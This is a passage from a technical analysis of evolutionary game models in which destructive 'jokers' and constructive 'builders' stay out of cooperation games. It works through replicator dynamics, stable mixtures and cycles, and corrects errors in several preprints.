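| Cooperators do better than defectors | when jokers exceed one third | never |
| A few cooperators can invade jokers | yes | no |
| Point where all three types balance | 13.3%, 53.3%, 33.3% | none |
| Outcome without mutation | repeated cycles | jokers only |

With the other eight entries fixed, any positive value for this entry, even one below 0.2, produces the cycle. If the value is negative, neither cooperators nor defectors can invade a population of jokers.

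The two values differ by 0.5, which is r − 1, the net gain from investing alone. The harm of 0.3 is the same in both versions.

### Why cooperators lose ground to defectors

Under the replicator equation, the logarithm of each type's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population average. Subtracting the defectors' rate from the cooperators' removes the average:

d ln(x/y)/dt = P_C − P_D.

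If cooperators and defectors receive the same payoff from the third type, that payoff cancels too, leaving

d ln(x/y)/dt = −(Dg·x + Dr·y).

In a prisoner's dilemma, Dg and Dr are both positive, so the ratio of cooperators to defectors falls while both strategies are present. This happens regardless of how much harm the third type does, how much it earns or how common it is. The same holds with several kinds of non-participant, provided each one treats cooperators and defectors alike. The ratio falls under the replicator equation and under any other rule that gives the strategy with the higher payoff a higher per-capita growth rate.

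Destroyers can only slow the decline of cooperators relative to defectors. With Dg = Dr = 0.5, the ratio of cooperators to defectors halves in about 2.8 time units if half the population are destroyers, and in about 14 if 90% are, because participants then seldom meet. Cooperators can still increase for a while if destroyers are becoming less common, but defectors then increase even faster.

Mutation can't produce a burst in which cooperators outnumber defectors either. With equal mutation rates between all types, it adds μ(1/x − 1/y) to the right side of the equation. This term is positive when cooperators are rarer than defectors and zero when the two are equally common. Selection still favours defectors at that point, so once cooperators are in the minority among participants, they stay there.

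The two-player joker game escapes this argument because its equation has an extra term:

d ln(x/y)/dt = −(1 − r/2)(x + y) + (r − 1)z.

The last term is the gain from investing alone, multiplied by the chance of meeting a joker.

### What a lone participant receives

The decisive payoff is the one a cooperator receives when nobody else takes part. In the joker model, the cooperator still gains from its effort, but in the two-player model of 2024 it neither bears the cost nor receives a return.

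The same change stops cooperators from invading jokers in larger groups. In the standard example, a lone cooperator among four jokers nets 0.4. If it cannot invest, it earns −1.6, exactly like a lone defector. If it invests and the effort is wasted, it earns −2.6. Reducing the harm doesn't help, since without a return the newcomer's payoff is at best −(n − 1)h, which is negative for any positive h. Cooperators could then displace jokers only by starting from a large enough share, which is

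h/(r − 1 + h)

if there are no defectors, or about 17% in the standard example.

Khatun, Shen and Tanimoto (2024), in *Optional participation only provides a narrow scope for sustaining cooperation*, studied this kind of change in groups of five with r = 3. When mutation was very rare, cooperation did not survive with non-participants who harmed the group, whether or not they earned anything. A population of non-participants resisted invasion by cooperators, as in the two-player dilemmas. The paper links the difference from the joker model to its own model's requirement that more than one person take part. The cycle disappears here even though the group still has five members, which is further evidence against group size as the explanation.

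The paper's description of the rule doesn't quite match its formula, and the mismatch affects the result. In the description, a lone participant has to act as a non-participant and receives the outside payoff a, and non-participants suffer no damage. But the formula for the average payoff also subtracts the harm done by all n − 1 others, so the lone participant earns a − (n − 1)h. With a = 0, this is the larger-group version of the two-player rule from 2024.

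If the lone participant is spared the damage, as the description implies, the joker cycle returns. In the standard example with a = 0, a lone cooperator among jokers earns 0, the same as they do, so the outcome depends on the rare groups with two participants. Two cooperators in a group with three jokers share 6 − 1.2 = 4.8, and each nets 1.4. In a population of jokers and a few cooperators, the cooperators therefore earn more on average and spread. If there are also defectors, cooperators still increase relative to defectors while jokers are common, because in a group with two participants each contribution of 1 returns 1.5 to the contributor.

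The three types then balance at about 7% cooperators, 47% defectors and 46% jokers. A function like V in the analysis of the original joker game falls along every other path, so the population again spirals outwards. In general, this version of the cycle requires r > 2 and

h < 2(r − 1)/(n − 2).

For n = 5 and r = 3, the limit is 1.33, compared with 0.5 in the original joker game. Cancelling the game takes away the lone cooperator's profit but also protects the cooperator from the worst damage.

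Song and colleagues also cancel the game when only one person takes part, and they find similar results. In their finite population, with r = 3 and an outside payoff of 0.5, the probability of switching from non-participation to cooperation or punishment was 0.16 when non-participants were harmless and 0.05 when they caused a harm of 1, though the cycle continued. With the same harm and an outside payoff of 1, the population spent 85% of the time in non-participation. Their model includes punishers, so it is not a direct test of the joker game.

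The number of players matters under this rule. In a group of two, a joker leaves only one participant, so the game is cancelled and cooperators and defectors receive the same payoff. The ratio argument applies, and cooperators die out. Larger groups can shrink to two participants and still produce something. The same limit, r > 2, applies to the loner game of Hauert and colleagues.

The next table compares the three rules for non-participants who earn nothing themselves.

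| What happens to a lone cooperator | Groups of two, 1 < r < 2 | Groups of five, r = 3, h = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Invests, keeps the return and bears the damage | cycle if r > 1 + h | cycle |
| Does not invest but bears the damage | jokers take over | jokers take over |
| Does not invest and escapes the damage | cooperators die out | cycle |

Frequent mutation can hide the difference between the rules. In Khatun and colleagues' group game, a mutation rate of 0.01 restored some cooperation when the harm was small. Their rate counts mutation to both other types together, so it corresponds to 0.005 in the joker paper. Cooperation plausibly returned because small harm lowers the share cooperators need to displace non-participants. At h = 0.05 and a = 0, that share is only 2.4%, which mutation can supply. Khatun and colleagues also say that jokers support cooperation only at high mutation rates,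 but this applies to their own variant, not the original model.

### Which real situations fit each rule

The joker model's rule fits a resource that one person can maintain alone and that the remaining users divide among themselves. The last household on an irrigation channel still has a reason to clear it, because it gets all the water. When five households used the channel, the other four got most of the benefit of its work. If vandals have stopped using the water, more is left for everyone else, and clearing the channel is worthwhile as long as the extra water is worth more than the labor and the damage combined.

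A bridge is different because, unless it is crowded, the people who cross it gain nothing when others stop using it. Khatun, Shen and Tanimoto imagine two villages connected by a bridge, where some people cross in their own boats instead and the spiteful ones damage the bridge. Suppose that a repair costs 1 and is worth 0.6 to each user, regardless of how many there are. The total benefit is 3 with five users, as in the standard example, but with one user it is only 0.6, which is less than the repair costs. The advantage of leaving the work to others is 0.4 in a group of any size, so vandals who stay off the bridge can never make cooperation the better choice. The joker effect therefore requires a benefit that is divided, so that each person's share grows when others leave, and the term "public good" tends to obscure this.

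Other kinds of cooperation need a partner. In Sigmund's gift game, if the other person has opted out, the giver has nobody to give to, and so keeps the 5 dollars and receives nothing. The two-player table of 2024 fits this case well, with h as any damage the other person does besides refusing to play. A knowledge-sharing group with one remaining member is similar, since that member has nobody to learn from.

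The table fits less well when people commit before they know who will turn up. A hunter who sets out after a stag and finds no companions has lost the day, so this cooperator does worse against a destroyer than a defector does. This makes recovery even harder.

Whether a lone participant escapes the damage depends on what the destroyers attack. Disrupting a meeting does no harm if the meeting is cancelled for lack of people, but poisoning a well harms a lone user as much as it would harm each member of a group. Some projects also switch rules as they grow. One person can clear a ditch but not build a dam, so the same village might support a joker cycle for one task and not for the other.

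### Harm divided among participants or suffered by each

The models also differ in how they distribute damage. In the joker game, participants split the harm, but each of them could instead suffer it in full, as with air pollution. In groups of two, both assumptions give the same payoffs because a joker can harm only the other player. The way harm is divided therefore cannot explain why the two-player models disagree.

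In larger groups, it changes the size of the effect but not the conditions for the cycle. A lone cooperator among jokers bears all the damage either way, so the threshold remains r > 1 + (n − 1)h. Jokers still beat defectors. What changes is the equation for the share of jokers, which becomes

dz/dt = z(1 − z)[h(n − 1)z − (r − 1)f],

where f is again the cooperators' share of the participants. For n = 5, r = 3 and h = 0.4, the two versions compare as follows.

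| | Participants divide the harm | Each participant suffers it in full |
|---|---|---|
| Loss to each of three participants from two jokers | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| Payoff of a lone cooperator among jokers | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cooperators at the balance point | 7.9% | 19.3% |
| Defectors at the balance point | 51.4% | 40.0% |
| Jokers at the balance point | 40.7% | 40.7% |
| Growth rate of jokers who make up 1% of a defector population | 0.004 | 0.016 |

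The jokers' share at the balance point is the same because it depends only on how many people take part. Cooperators have to be more common there, since offsetting the extra damage takes more public good. Populations near the point still move away from it.

The last row matters most for the length of the cycle, because rare jokers spread four times faster when each participant suffers the full harm, which shortens the long period of defection. Arenas and colleagues' assumption that participants divide the damage is therefore conservative, since the cycle still appears even though the assumption makes defectors harder to displace.

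### Destroyers whose numbers do not change

So far, the third type has spread or declined according to its payoff. Some destructive agents don't respond to payoffs. A village may face a constant number of vandals from elsewhere, or a population may contain people who never copy anyone. If the jokers' share z is fixed, only cooperators and defectors compete.

In the joker game, the advantage of defecting depends only on z, the share of jokers, so either cooperators or defectors always win outright. For n = 5 and r = 3, the winner changes at 40.7% jokers, which is also the share at the balance point. In the two-player game with r = 1.5, it changes at one third jokers.

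A small change in the fixed share can therefore have a large effect. With h = 0.4 and 40% jokers, everyone else ends up defecting, and each participant loses 0.26 on average. With 50% jokers, everyone else ends up cooperating and earns about 1.63. With harmless abstainers instead of jokers, the cooperators would earn the full 2.

If something other than harm keeps enough non-participants in the population, the damage jokers do is therefore a pure loss. Jokers also do harm without helping cooperation if their fixed share is below the threshold.

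With the payoffs of the two-player model, no fixed share of destroyers helps cooperators in a prisoner's dilemma, because the ratio argument still applies.

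## What changes when the third strategy raises the payoffs of others?

Constructive agents (builders) stay out of the game and help everyone who plays. In the two-player dilemmas, they do no more than destroyers to bring cooperators back, but they change what happens to defectors. Khatun and colleagues kept the payoff table they used for destroyers but replaced the loss of h with a gain of b, so a cooperator or defector who meets a builder receives b. A builder always earns a. Because cooperators and defectors gain the same b, the ratio of cooperators to defectors still falls in a prisoner's dilemma.

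### Where the dividing line lies

Like destroyers, rare builders can enter a population of defectors if a is above 0, and they can never enter a population of cooperators.

When builders are common, the size of the benefit b they give others matters. A rare cooperator or defector receives b in almost every meeting, while the builders earn a, so it can invade if b is above a but dies out if b is below a. The outcomes therefore change at b = a, not at b = 0, and a builder who helps others a little but earns more by staying out has much the same effect as one who harms them.

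At exactly b = a, the builder is the loner of the two-player literature.

The table lists the stable outcomes on each side of the line. In chicken, these outcomes also depend on M, the average payoff that cooperators and defectors earn in their usual mixture.

| Game | b below a | b above a |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | builders only | defectors and builders together |
| Stag hunt | cooperators only, or builders only | cooperators only, or defectors and builders together |
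| Chicken, a below M | cooperators and defectors together, or builders only | cooperators and defectors together |
| Chicken, a above M | builders only | all three types together |
| Harmony | cooperators only, or builders only | cooperators only |

### Builders who gain more than they give

Suppose a = 0.2 and b = 0.1. In a population of defectors and builders, a defector earns at most 0.1 and a builder always earns 0.2, so builders take over. They grow from 1% to half of the population in about 25 time units, compared with about 19 for destroyers who earn the same and do harm of 0.3. The gifts slow the takeover slightly because they raise the payoffs of the defectors whom the builders are replacing.

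In a population of only cooperators and builders, cooperators win if their share is above

(a − b)/(1 − b).

Without defectors, cooperation wins in the example if participants make up more than 11% of the population. The threshold would be 20% if the third type gave nothing. Defectors raise it. In the Harmony game with Dg = Dr = −0.5, if half of the participants defect at the start, cooperation wins only when participants make up more than about 17% of the population.

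The rule for converting destroyers into harmless exiters also applies to builders, with −b in place of h. One builder has the same effect on the population's path as (a − b)/a exiters with the same payoff, which is half an exiter in the example. This weight falls to zero as b approaches a. When b exceeds a, the weight is negative, and builders produce outcomes that exiters cannot.

The next table gives the percentage of starting mixtures that lead to the cooperative state, assuming every mixture is equally likely. As before, a is 0.2 and the dilemma strengths are 0.5 or −0.5. The preprint does not include these calculations.

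| Game | Cooperative state | No builders | b = 0.1 | b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | none | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Chicken | half cooperators, half defectors | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Stag hunt | all cooperators | 50% | 48% | 50% |
| Harmony | all cooperators | 100% | 94% | 100% |

Builders harm cooperation by drawing people out of the game. Generosity removes this harm, but it doesn't enlarge the basin of cooperation beyond its original size in any of the four games.

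### Builders who give more than they gain

Now suppose that a = 0.2 and b = 0.5. When builders are rare, defectors earn almost nothing and builders spread. When builders are common, defectors collect nearly 0.5 per meeting and spread instead. If w is the share of builders, a defector earns b·w on average and a builder earns a, so the two types do equally well at

w = a/b.

In the example, the population settles at 40% builders and 60% defectors. A small deviation from this mixture shrinks at the rate a(b − a)/b, or 0.12, and so halves in about six time units.

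A cooperator who enters the mixture receives the same gifts as a defector but loses Dr whenever it meets a defector. Cooperators therefore cannot invade in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, where Dr is positive, but they can in chicken and harmony, where Dr is negative.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the mixture of defectors and builders is the only stable state. If almost everyone starts as a builder and most of the few participants cooperate, cooperators can become common for a while. Defectors then displace them, and the share of builders rises again to 40%.

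**Stag hunt.** Cooperators win if they start as more than half of the participants, just as they would without builders. Otherwise the population ends up as a mixture of defectors and builders. Builders make it somewhat easier for a large group of cooperators to join later and take over, because the newcomers only have to match the defectors in number. Only 60% of the mixture defects, so the newcomers need to make up 37.5% of the enlarged population, compared with half if everyone had been a defector.

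**Chicken.** With Dg = 0.5 and Dr = −0.5, M is 0.75. Builders earn only 0.2, so they die out and leave the usual mixture behind. Builders can persist if cooperating with a defector gains very little. With Dr = −0.05, for example, the usual mixture has only 9% cooperators and M falls to 0.14, which is below the builders' payoff. All three types then coexist, and participants make up a share

(b − a)/(b − M)

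of the population. The result is 7.5% cooperators, 75% defectors and 17.5% builders. There are still ten defectors for each cooperator, as there would be without builders. The average payoff rises from 0.14 to 0.2.

In the Harmony game, cooperators displace defectors and then earn 1 from each other, which is more than builders earn. Universal cooperation is the only stable outcome, as it is without builders. Defectors and builders can coexist at an equilibrium in this game too, but a few cooperators are enough to destabilize it.

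Khatun and colleagues call the effect on the chicken game negligible in their abstract. That applies when a is below M, but their analysis also includes the three-way mixture, which completely replaces the usual one.

### Why a larger gift leaves nobody better off

In the mixture of defectors and builders, everyone earns the payoff a. Builders earn a by definition, and defectors multiply until the average gift they receive is worth the same. The size of the gift affects only how many of each type there are.

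| Gift (b) | Builders | Defectors | Everyone earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 80% | 20% | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 60% | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 25% | 75% | 0.2 |

If the gift rises from 0.5 to 0.8, defectors at first earn 0.32 and the population average rises to 0.27. But the higher payoff attracts more defectors until the average returns to 0.2. Doubling the gift eventually halves the share of builders in the population. If the number of builders were fixed, defectors could keep the extra income.

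The average payoff of 0.2 is higher than the 0 everyone earns under universal defection, but only a fifth of what universal cooperation would provide. The whole improvement comes from the builders' outside payoff. In a prisoner's dilemma with positive a, destroyers, harmless exiters and builders all lead to an average payoff of a, whether they displace the defectors or live alongside them. In the stag hunt, builders raise the payoff of a failed hunt from 0 to a and leave the payoff of a successful hunt at 1.

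*Benefits of tolerance in public goods games* (2015) notes the same limit for loners. A gift adds to what participants receive but doesn't lift this limit, because new participants can always come and share in it.

### Builders who earn nothing

When a = 0, the mixture contains no builders at all. A defector among builders earns b·w and a builder earns 0, so the share of builders in a population of these two types changes at the rate

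dw/dt = −b·w²(1 − w).

Builders disappear, but their decline slows as they become rare because they then give little in total. With b = 0.5, their share of the population takes about 205 time units to fall from 50% to 1%.

Khatun and colleagues' preprint reports the opposite, that defection is unstable in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt when a = 0. The cause is the same sign error that affected their result for destroyers. Near universal defection, they obtain

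dv/dt = b·v²

where v again equals the negative of the third type's share, −w, so the equation describes builders dying out. The preprint also contradicts itself here. It lists the mixture with a share a/b of builders as stable for every a from 0 up to b, and at a = 0 that mixture is universal defection.

Correcting the sign reverses the comparison between destroyers and builders that receive no payoff. The destroyers displace defectors, but the builders cannot, because they keep the defectors' payoff above their own.

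### Builders in the public goods game

*The dual role of constructive agents in public goods games* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2024) studies builders in groups, where the builders receive no payoff. It was the first version of *Constructive agents nullify the ability of destructive agents to foster cooperation*. The payoffs are the same as in the joker game, except that each builder adds b to the total the participants share, whereas each joker subtracted h from it.

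Suppose a group has two cooperators, one defector and two builders, with n = 5, r = 3 and b = 0.4. The cooperators' contributions produce 6 and the builders add 0.8, so the three participants share 6.8 equally. The defector earns 2.27, each cooperator earns 1.27 after subtracting its contribution of 1, and the builders earn nothing.

Dong and colleagues worked out which types can invade which others in a population of M people. (This M is unrelated to the payoff M in chicken.) Cooperators and defectors fare against each other as they do in the joker game, so the table covers only the contests with builders. The numbers in brackets are for the example in a very large population.

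| Newcomer | Residents | Newcomer earns | Residents earn | When does the newcomer spread? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | Cooperators | 0 | r − 1 + b/(M − 1) (2) | if r < 1 − b/(M − 1) |
| Cooperator | Builders | r − 1 + (n − 1)b (3.6) | 0 | if r > 1 − (n − 1)b |
| Defector | Builders | (n − 1)b (1.6) | 0 | always |
| Builder | Defectors | 0 | b/(M − 1) (just above 0) | never |

Jokers invade defectors in the joker game of Arenas and colleagues, but defectors invade builders, which breaks the cycle found in that game. When r is above 1, cooperators also beat builders, and defectors beat cooperators, so the population ends up defecting.

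Builders do leave smaller groups behind, which helped cooperators in the joker game. With n = 5 and r = 3, cooperators still do better than defectors whenever non-participants exceed 40.7% of the population. But every participant earns more than a builder while there are any gifts or contributions to share. In the notation used for jokers, where f is the cooperators' share of the participants and g is the effective group size, the builders' share changes at the rate

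dw/dt = −w(1 − w)[b(n/g − 1) + (r − 1)f].

This is always negative when r is above 1, so builders soon fall below 40.7% and cooperators permanently lose their advantage. If builders start at 80% and only a tiny fraction of the participants cooperate, that fraction grows about 3.5-fold before it declines. Harmless abstainers decline more slowly than builders, which gives cooperators more time.

Mutation keeps a few builders in the population without changing the outcome. With b = 0.4 and a mutation rate of 0.005, a rough calculation gives about 92% defectors, 7% builders and 1% cooperators. Builders are more common than cooperators because they earn only slightly less than defectors when gifts are rare, whereas cooperators lose more by contributing.

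### The cases in which contributing destroys value

Dong and colleagues divide the results into three regions, but two of them lie below r = 1. They ran the model once in each.

| Condition in a large population | Values used | Cooperators and builders without defectors |
|---|---|---|
| r < 1 − (n − 1)b | r = 0.35, b = 0.125 | builders displace cooperators |
| 1 − (n − 1)b < r < 1 | r = 0.35, b = 1.5 | each can invade the other |
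| r > 1 | r = 3.5, b = 1.5 | cooperators displace builders |

Defectors prevailed in all three runs. But at r = 0.35, a contribution of 1 produces only 0.35 for the whole group. If everyone contributes, each person loses 0.65, so everyone is better off if all defect, and there is no social dilemma. Only the bottom row represents the social dilemma that the model is meant to study.

In the middle case, which Dong and colleagues call a state of antagonism, cooperators and builders coexist stably when there are no defectors. Cooperators can keep making wasteful contributions as long as enough builders support them. With n = 5, the population balances at about 70% cooperators and 30% builders, and everyone earns zero. A defector who enters gets the same support from builders without contributing, so its descendants take over.

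Dong and colleagues describe builders' help as costly, but the model sets a builder's payoff at 0, with no cost subtracted. If it included the cost of helping, builders would have a negative payoff and die out faster.

### Paying builders in the public goods game

The builders' failure in this game depends on their earning nothing. If they receive an outside payoff a, and a lone cooperator can still invest and keep the return, the equations for jokers also apply to builders, with h replaced by −b. Dong and colleagues do not analyse this case in either version of their paper.

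All three types then earn the same when non-participants are at their usual balance share and cooperators make up

f₀ = [a − b(n/r − 1)]/(r − 1)

of the participants. For this to be positive, a must be above b(n/r − 1), which is 0.27 with n = 5, r = 3 and b = 0.4. If a is 0.5, the population balances at 7% cooperators, 52% defectors and 41% builders, and everyone earns 0.5. Harmless loners with the same payoff would have 15% cooperators at their balance point, so the gift roughly halves cooperation there.

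But the gift also makes the balance point stable. The quantity V, which falls along every path in the joker game and stays constant in the loner game, now changes at the rate

dV/dt = r·n·b(1/g − 1/r)².

It therefore rises until the population reaches the balance point, where V is largest. If builders become too common, each participant receives more gifts and participating becomes more attractive, which brings the builders' share back down. Jokers' growth, by contrast, reinforces itself. In the example, the population spirals inwards, and a small disturbance shrinks by more than 95% in one turn of about 25 time units. Paid builders can thus sustain a small, steady amount of cooperation without mutation, whereas jokers produce brief bursts of it.

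If builders earn more than zero but less than b(n/r − 1), no cooperators remain. With a = 0.2, for example, the population settles at about 34% builders and 66% defectors, all earning 0.2. This is the same kind of mixture as in the two-player prisoner's dilemma.

### A gift can help or ruin altruistic punishment

Song and colleagues found a similar dependence on the builders' own payoff in their finite-population game with punishers. They worked out when non-participants have an advantage over defectors if one averages over the possible compositions of a group. The condition is

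a ≥ b(n·H − 2n + 1)/(n − 1), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n.

For groups of five, a must therefore be at least about 0.6 times b. In their calculations with b = 1 and r = 3, punishers likewise prevailed only when a was above about 0.6.

With a = 0.5, punishers made up 86% of the long-run population when non-participants had no effect on others. When each non-participant gave a benefit of 1, defectors took over completely. The benefit made defecting more attractive than not participating, so non-participants could no longer displace defectors and allow punishers to spread.

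A higher outside payoff reversed the effect. With a = 1, non-participants could displace defectors despite the gift, and the gift made it easier for cooperators and punishers to displace the non-participants. Punishers then reached 88%, and they could prevail with a return factor r of about 1.4 instead of 2.

Song and colleagues' figure of 100% defectors at a = 0.5 depends partly on their assumption that one type always takes over before the next mutant appears. In an infinite population with the same payoffs, defectors would coexist with about 36% non-participants. A few cooperators still could not invade that mixture, because groups would remain too large for contributing to raise a player's own payoff.

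## What happens when destroyers and builders are present together?

Builders cancel some of the harm that destroyers do, so the outcome depends on the average effect of the two types, which depends on the ratio of builders to destroyers. In the two-player games without mutation, this ratio never changes, and different starting ratios lead to different end states. In the public goods game with equal mutation rates, the ratio settles at one.

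### Several stable states in the two-player games

Khatun and colleagues combined their payoff tables for destroyers and builders into one four-strategy table, in which both types of non-participant still earn a payoff of a. They report these stable states.

| Game | b below a | b above a |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | destroyers and builders | defectors, destroyers and builders; destroyers and builders; destroyers only |
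| Stag hunt | cooperators only; destroyers and builders | the three states above; cooperators only |
| Harmony | cooperators only; destroyers and builders | the same as for b below a |
| Chicken, a below M | cooperators and defectors; destroyers and builders | the same as for b below a |
| Chicken, a above M | destroyers and builders | the same as for b below a |

As before, M is the average payoff in the usual mixture of cooperators and defectors in chicken. The preprint describes the prisoner's dilemma with b above a as tri-stable and the stag hunt as quad-stable. Some passages call the second state a mixture of destruction and cooperation, but no cooperators survive in it.

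These states are easier to understand from the number of builders per destroyer, ρ = w/z. As with the ratio of cooperators to defectors, only the difference in payoffs matters. Destroyers and builders both earn a, so

d ln(w/z)/dt = a − a = 0.

The two types always grow or shrink by the same factor, and ρ keeps its starting value. The average effect of a non-participant is therefore also constant:

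e = (ρb − h)/(1 + ρ).

For any given ρ, the game with four strategies is the same as a game with three strategies in which every non-participant has this effect e. The results for destroyers and builders alone then apply directly. In a prisoner's dilemma with positive a, non-participants displace everyone else if e is below a, and coexist with defectors if e is above a. Defectors therefore survive only if

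ρ > (a + h)/(b − a).

With a = 0.2, h = 0.3 and b = 0.6, this threshold is 1.25 builders per destroyer. The next table gives the end state of the prisoner's dilemma for several starting ratios.

| Builders per destroyer | Average effect (e) | Defectors | Destroyers | Builders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.30 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0% | 67% | 33% |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.30 | 33% | 22% | 44% |
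| 3 | 0.375 | 47% | 13% | 40% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 61% | 4% | 35% |
| no destroyers | 0.60 | 67% | 0% | 33% |

As with builders alone, everyone earns 0.2 in every row.

The three stable states of the prisoner's dilemma are thus parts of a continuous range. Destruction alone is the end where ρ is zero. If a population starts with all four types, its starting ratio determines its end state. In the stag hunt, a given ratio allows two possible end states, because cooperators can also take over if they are common enough at the start.

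No state with both destroyers and builders is stable in the usual sense. If a few destroyers become builders, nothing restores the old ratio, and the population settles at a slightly different mixture. Enough such changes can move it past the threshold at which defectors can spread. For example, defectors who enter a population of half destroyers and half builders die out. If a group of builders then arrives and raises the ratio to three builders per destroyer, defectors can spread until they make up 47% of the population.

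### Checking the preprint's stability results

The conserved ratio also reveals three mistakes in the preprint's appendix.

According to the appendix's calculation, when b is above a, a mixture of destroyers and builders is stable only if destroyers make up more than (b − a)/(h + b) of it. In the example this is 44%, or 1.25 builders per destroyer. The conclusion in the appendix that every mixture is stable is therefore too broad. When everyone is a non-participant, everyone earns a, so the shares don't change. The appendix is therefore also wrong to include a term that would pull a disturbed mixture back to its original ratio.

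For the mixture of defectors, destroyers and builders, the appendix lists three rates at which small disturbances grow. One of them, b − a, is positive here, which would make the mixture unstable. Khatun and colleagues nevertheless call the mixture stable, based on numerical results. They are right that the three strategies can coexist, because the correct value of that rate is zero, so a disturbance that changes the ratio neither grows nor shrinks.

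The third mistake affects the results for chicken. According to the appendix, a mixture of all four types is never stable. In the same preprint, however, cooperators, defectors and builders can coexist in chicken when M < a < b. Adding a few destroyers lowers the average effect e slightly, but the mixture survives as long as e stays above a. With Dg = 0.5, Dr = −0.05 and three builders per destroyer, M is 0.14 and the population settles at 6.7% cooperators, 66.7% defectors, 6.7% destroyers and 20% builders, with each type earning 0.2. The shares of cooperators, defectors and non-participants return to these values after a small change, but a change in the ratio of builders to destroyers again persists.

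Builders can also protect cooperation from destroyers in the harmony and stag hunt games. The percentages below are the share of starting mixtures of cooperators, defectors and non-participants that lead to full cooperation when Dg and Dr are 0.5 or −0.5, as in the earlier examples.

| Builders per destroyer | Stag hunt | Harmony |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 86% |
| above 1.25 | 50% | 100% |

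At a ratio of 0.5, gifts and harm cancel out, so the percentages are the same as with harmless exiters. Above a ratio of 1.25, the percentages are the same as with no non-participants.

### Why the ratio would not stay constant

The preprint's many end states depend on destroyers and builders earning exactly the same. If builders earn a_B and destroyers earn a_D, the equation for the ratio becomes

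d ln(w/z)/dt = a_B − a_D.

Suppose helping others lowers builders' payoff by 0.01, to 0.19, while destroyers get 0.2. Starting from three builders per destroyer, the ratio of builders to destroyers falls below the threshold after about 90 time units. Defectors then die out, and eventually only destroyers remain. If builders instead get slightly more than destroyers, the ratio rises, and the population ends up as a mixture of defectors and builders. In the prisoner's dilemma, any difference between the two payoffs, however small, leaves only one possible end state.

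Equal mutation rates also leave only one possible end state. Mutation creates as many builders as destroyers, and existing builders and destroyers grow or decline at the same rate, so the ratio of builders to destroyers approaches one whatever its initial value. In the example, one builder per destroyer is not enough for defectors to survive. At a mutation rate of 0.001, a population that starts at a ratio of 3 with 47% defectors falls below the threshold after roughly 600 time units. It then settles close to half destroyers and half builders, with a few cooperators and defectors produced by mutation.

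A simulation without mutation could therefore show several lasting mixtures, while adding slight mutation would eventually leave only one. Khatun and colleagues did not include mutation, but Dong and colleagues did in their public goods game.

### Both types in the public goods game

Dong and colleagues put destroyers and builders into the same public goods game, and neither type earns anything. Suppose a group has two cooperators, a defector, a destroyer and a builder, with r = 3.5, h = 3 and b = 1.65. The cooperators and the defector share 7 − 3 + 1.65 = 5.65. The defector receives 1.88, and each cooperator nets 0.88.

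The conserved ratio applies here too if there is no mutation, since both types of non-participant earn 0. With equal mutation rates, the ratio approaches one, whether the population settles at a steady mixture or keeps cycling. The average non-participant then does a net harm of

H = (h − b)/2.

The expected payoffs are exactly those of the joker game with harm H and a joker share of s = z + w, the combined share of the two types. An appendix to the revised paper also merges the two types into one. The only difference from the joker game is the mutation term, which adds non-participants at a rate of μ(2 − 4s) with four types, compared with μ(1 − 3z) for jokers alone.

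The joker cycle requires r > 1 + (n − 1)H when mutation is rare. For n = 5 and r = 3.5, H must therefore be positive and below 0.625, so h must exceed b by less than 1.25. A lone cooperator in a group with four non-participants, two of each type, nets

2.5 − 2h + 2b.

With h = 3, this is positive only if b is above 1.75.

Dong and colleagues ran the model at a mutation rate of 0.005 with h = 3 and several values of b. The third column of the table gives the outcome that the joker threshold predicts without allowing for mutation.

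| Benefit (b) | Net harm (H) | Prediction | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 1.175 | non-participants take over | destroyers and builders in equal numbers |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | non-participants take over | cycle of all four types |
| 1.65 | 0.675 | non-participants take over | cycle of all four types |
| 1.8 | 0.6 | cycle | cycle with lower peaks of cooperation than at b = 1.5 |
| 3 | 0 | mostly defectors, no cycle | defectors, destroyers and builders |
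| 4.5 | −0.75 | defectors take over | defectors |

The prediction is correct for four of the six runs. In the other two, net harm is above the threshold but the cycle continues.

### How mutation extends the cycle

Mutation explains both exceptions, because above the threshold cooperators can still spread if they start from a large enough share of the population. Without defectors, that share is about 3% when H is 0.675 and about 7% when H is 0.75.

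At H = 0.675, mutation at a rate of 0.005 produces enough cooperators to reach the required share. Even if almost everyone starts as a destroyer or a builder, cooperators increase and the cycle begins again.

At H = 0.75, mutation alone is not enough for cooperators to recover once they become too rare. The replicator-mutator equations have a stable state with only about 1% cooperators, in which nearly everyone is a destroyer or a builder. The population avoids this state if cooperators still exceed about 6% when these non-participants reach their peak. A rough integration of one cycle puts cooperators at about 6% to 7% at that point, just enough for them to recover. This fits the reported cycle, but it also suggests that a simulation with the same parameters should stay in the stable state if it starts with almost only non-participants.

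The last two rows of the previous table look like different outcomes, but the populations are similar. The equations give these approximate steady mixtures.

| | b = 3 | b = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | 2% | 2% |
| Defectors | 85% | 90% |
| Destroyers | 6% | 4% |
| Builders | 6% | 4% |

Mutation keeps every type present in both cases, so whether a type counts as part of the outcome depends on the minimum share the researcher sets.

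The equal numbers of destroyers and builders in the first run also come from mutation. Dong and colleagues attribute them to the lack of competition between the two types, but that only preserves whatever ratio the population already has. If mutants became builders twice as often as they became destroyers, the ratio of builders to destroyers would approach 2. With h = 3 and b = 1.65, the average non-participant would then give a net benefit of 0.1, and defectors would prevail and the cycle would not occur.

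### How the height of the cycle changes

Only the difference between h and b matters in the long run, so pairs of values with the same difference should produce the same cycle. Dong and colleagues tried two such pairs, h = 3 with b = 1.8 and h = 2.7 with b = 1.5, which both give a net harm of 0.6. Any lasting difference between the two cycles would have to come from the numerical method, although the starting mixtures could affect the first few rounds.

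Their other two runs in this comparison gave net harms of 0.75 and 0.45. They report that cooperation peaks at a lower level when builders give more or destroyers do less harm. This fits the joker game, where more harm produces wider cycles.

Mutation has a much larger effect on the peaks. With h = 3 and b = 1.5, the reported results are as follows.

| Mutation rate | Highest share of cooperators | Behavior |
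|---|---|---|
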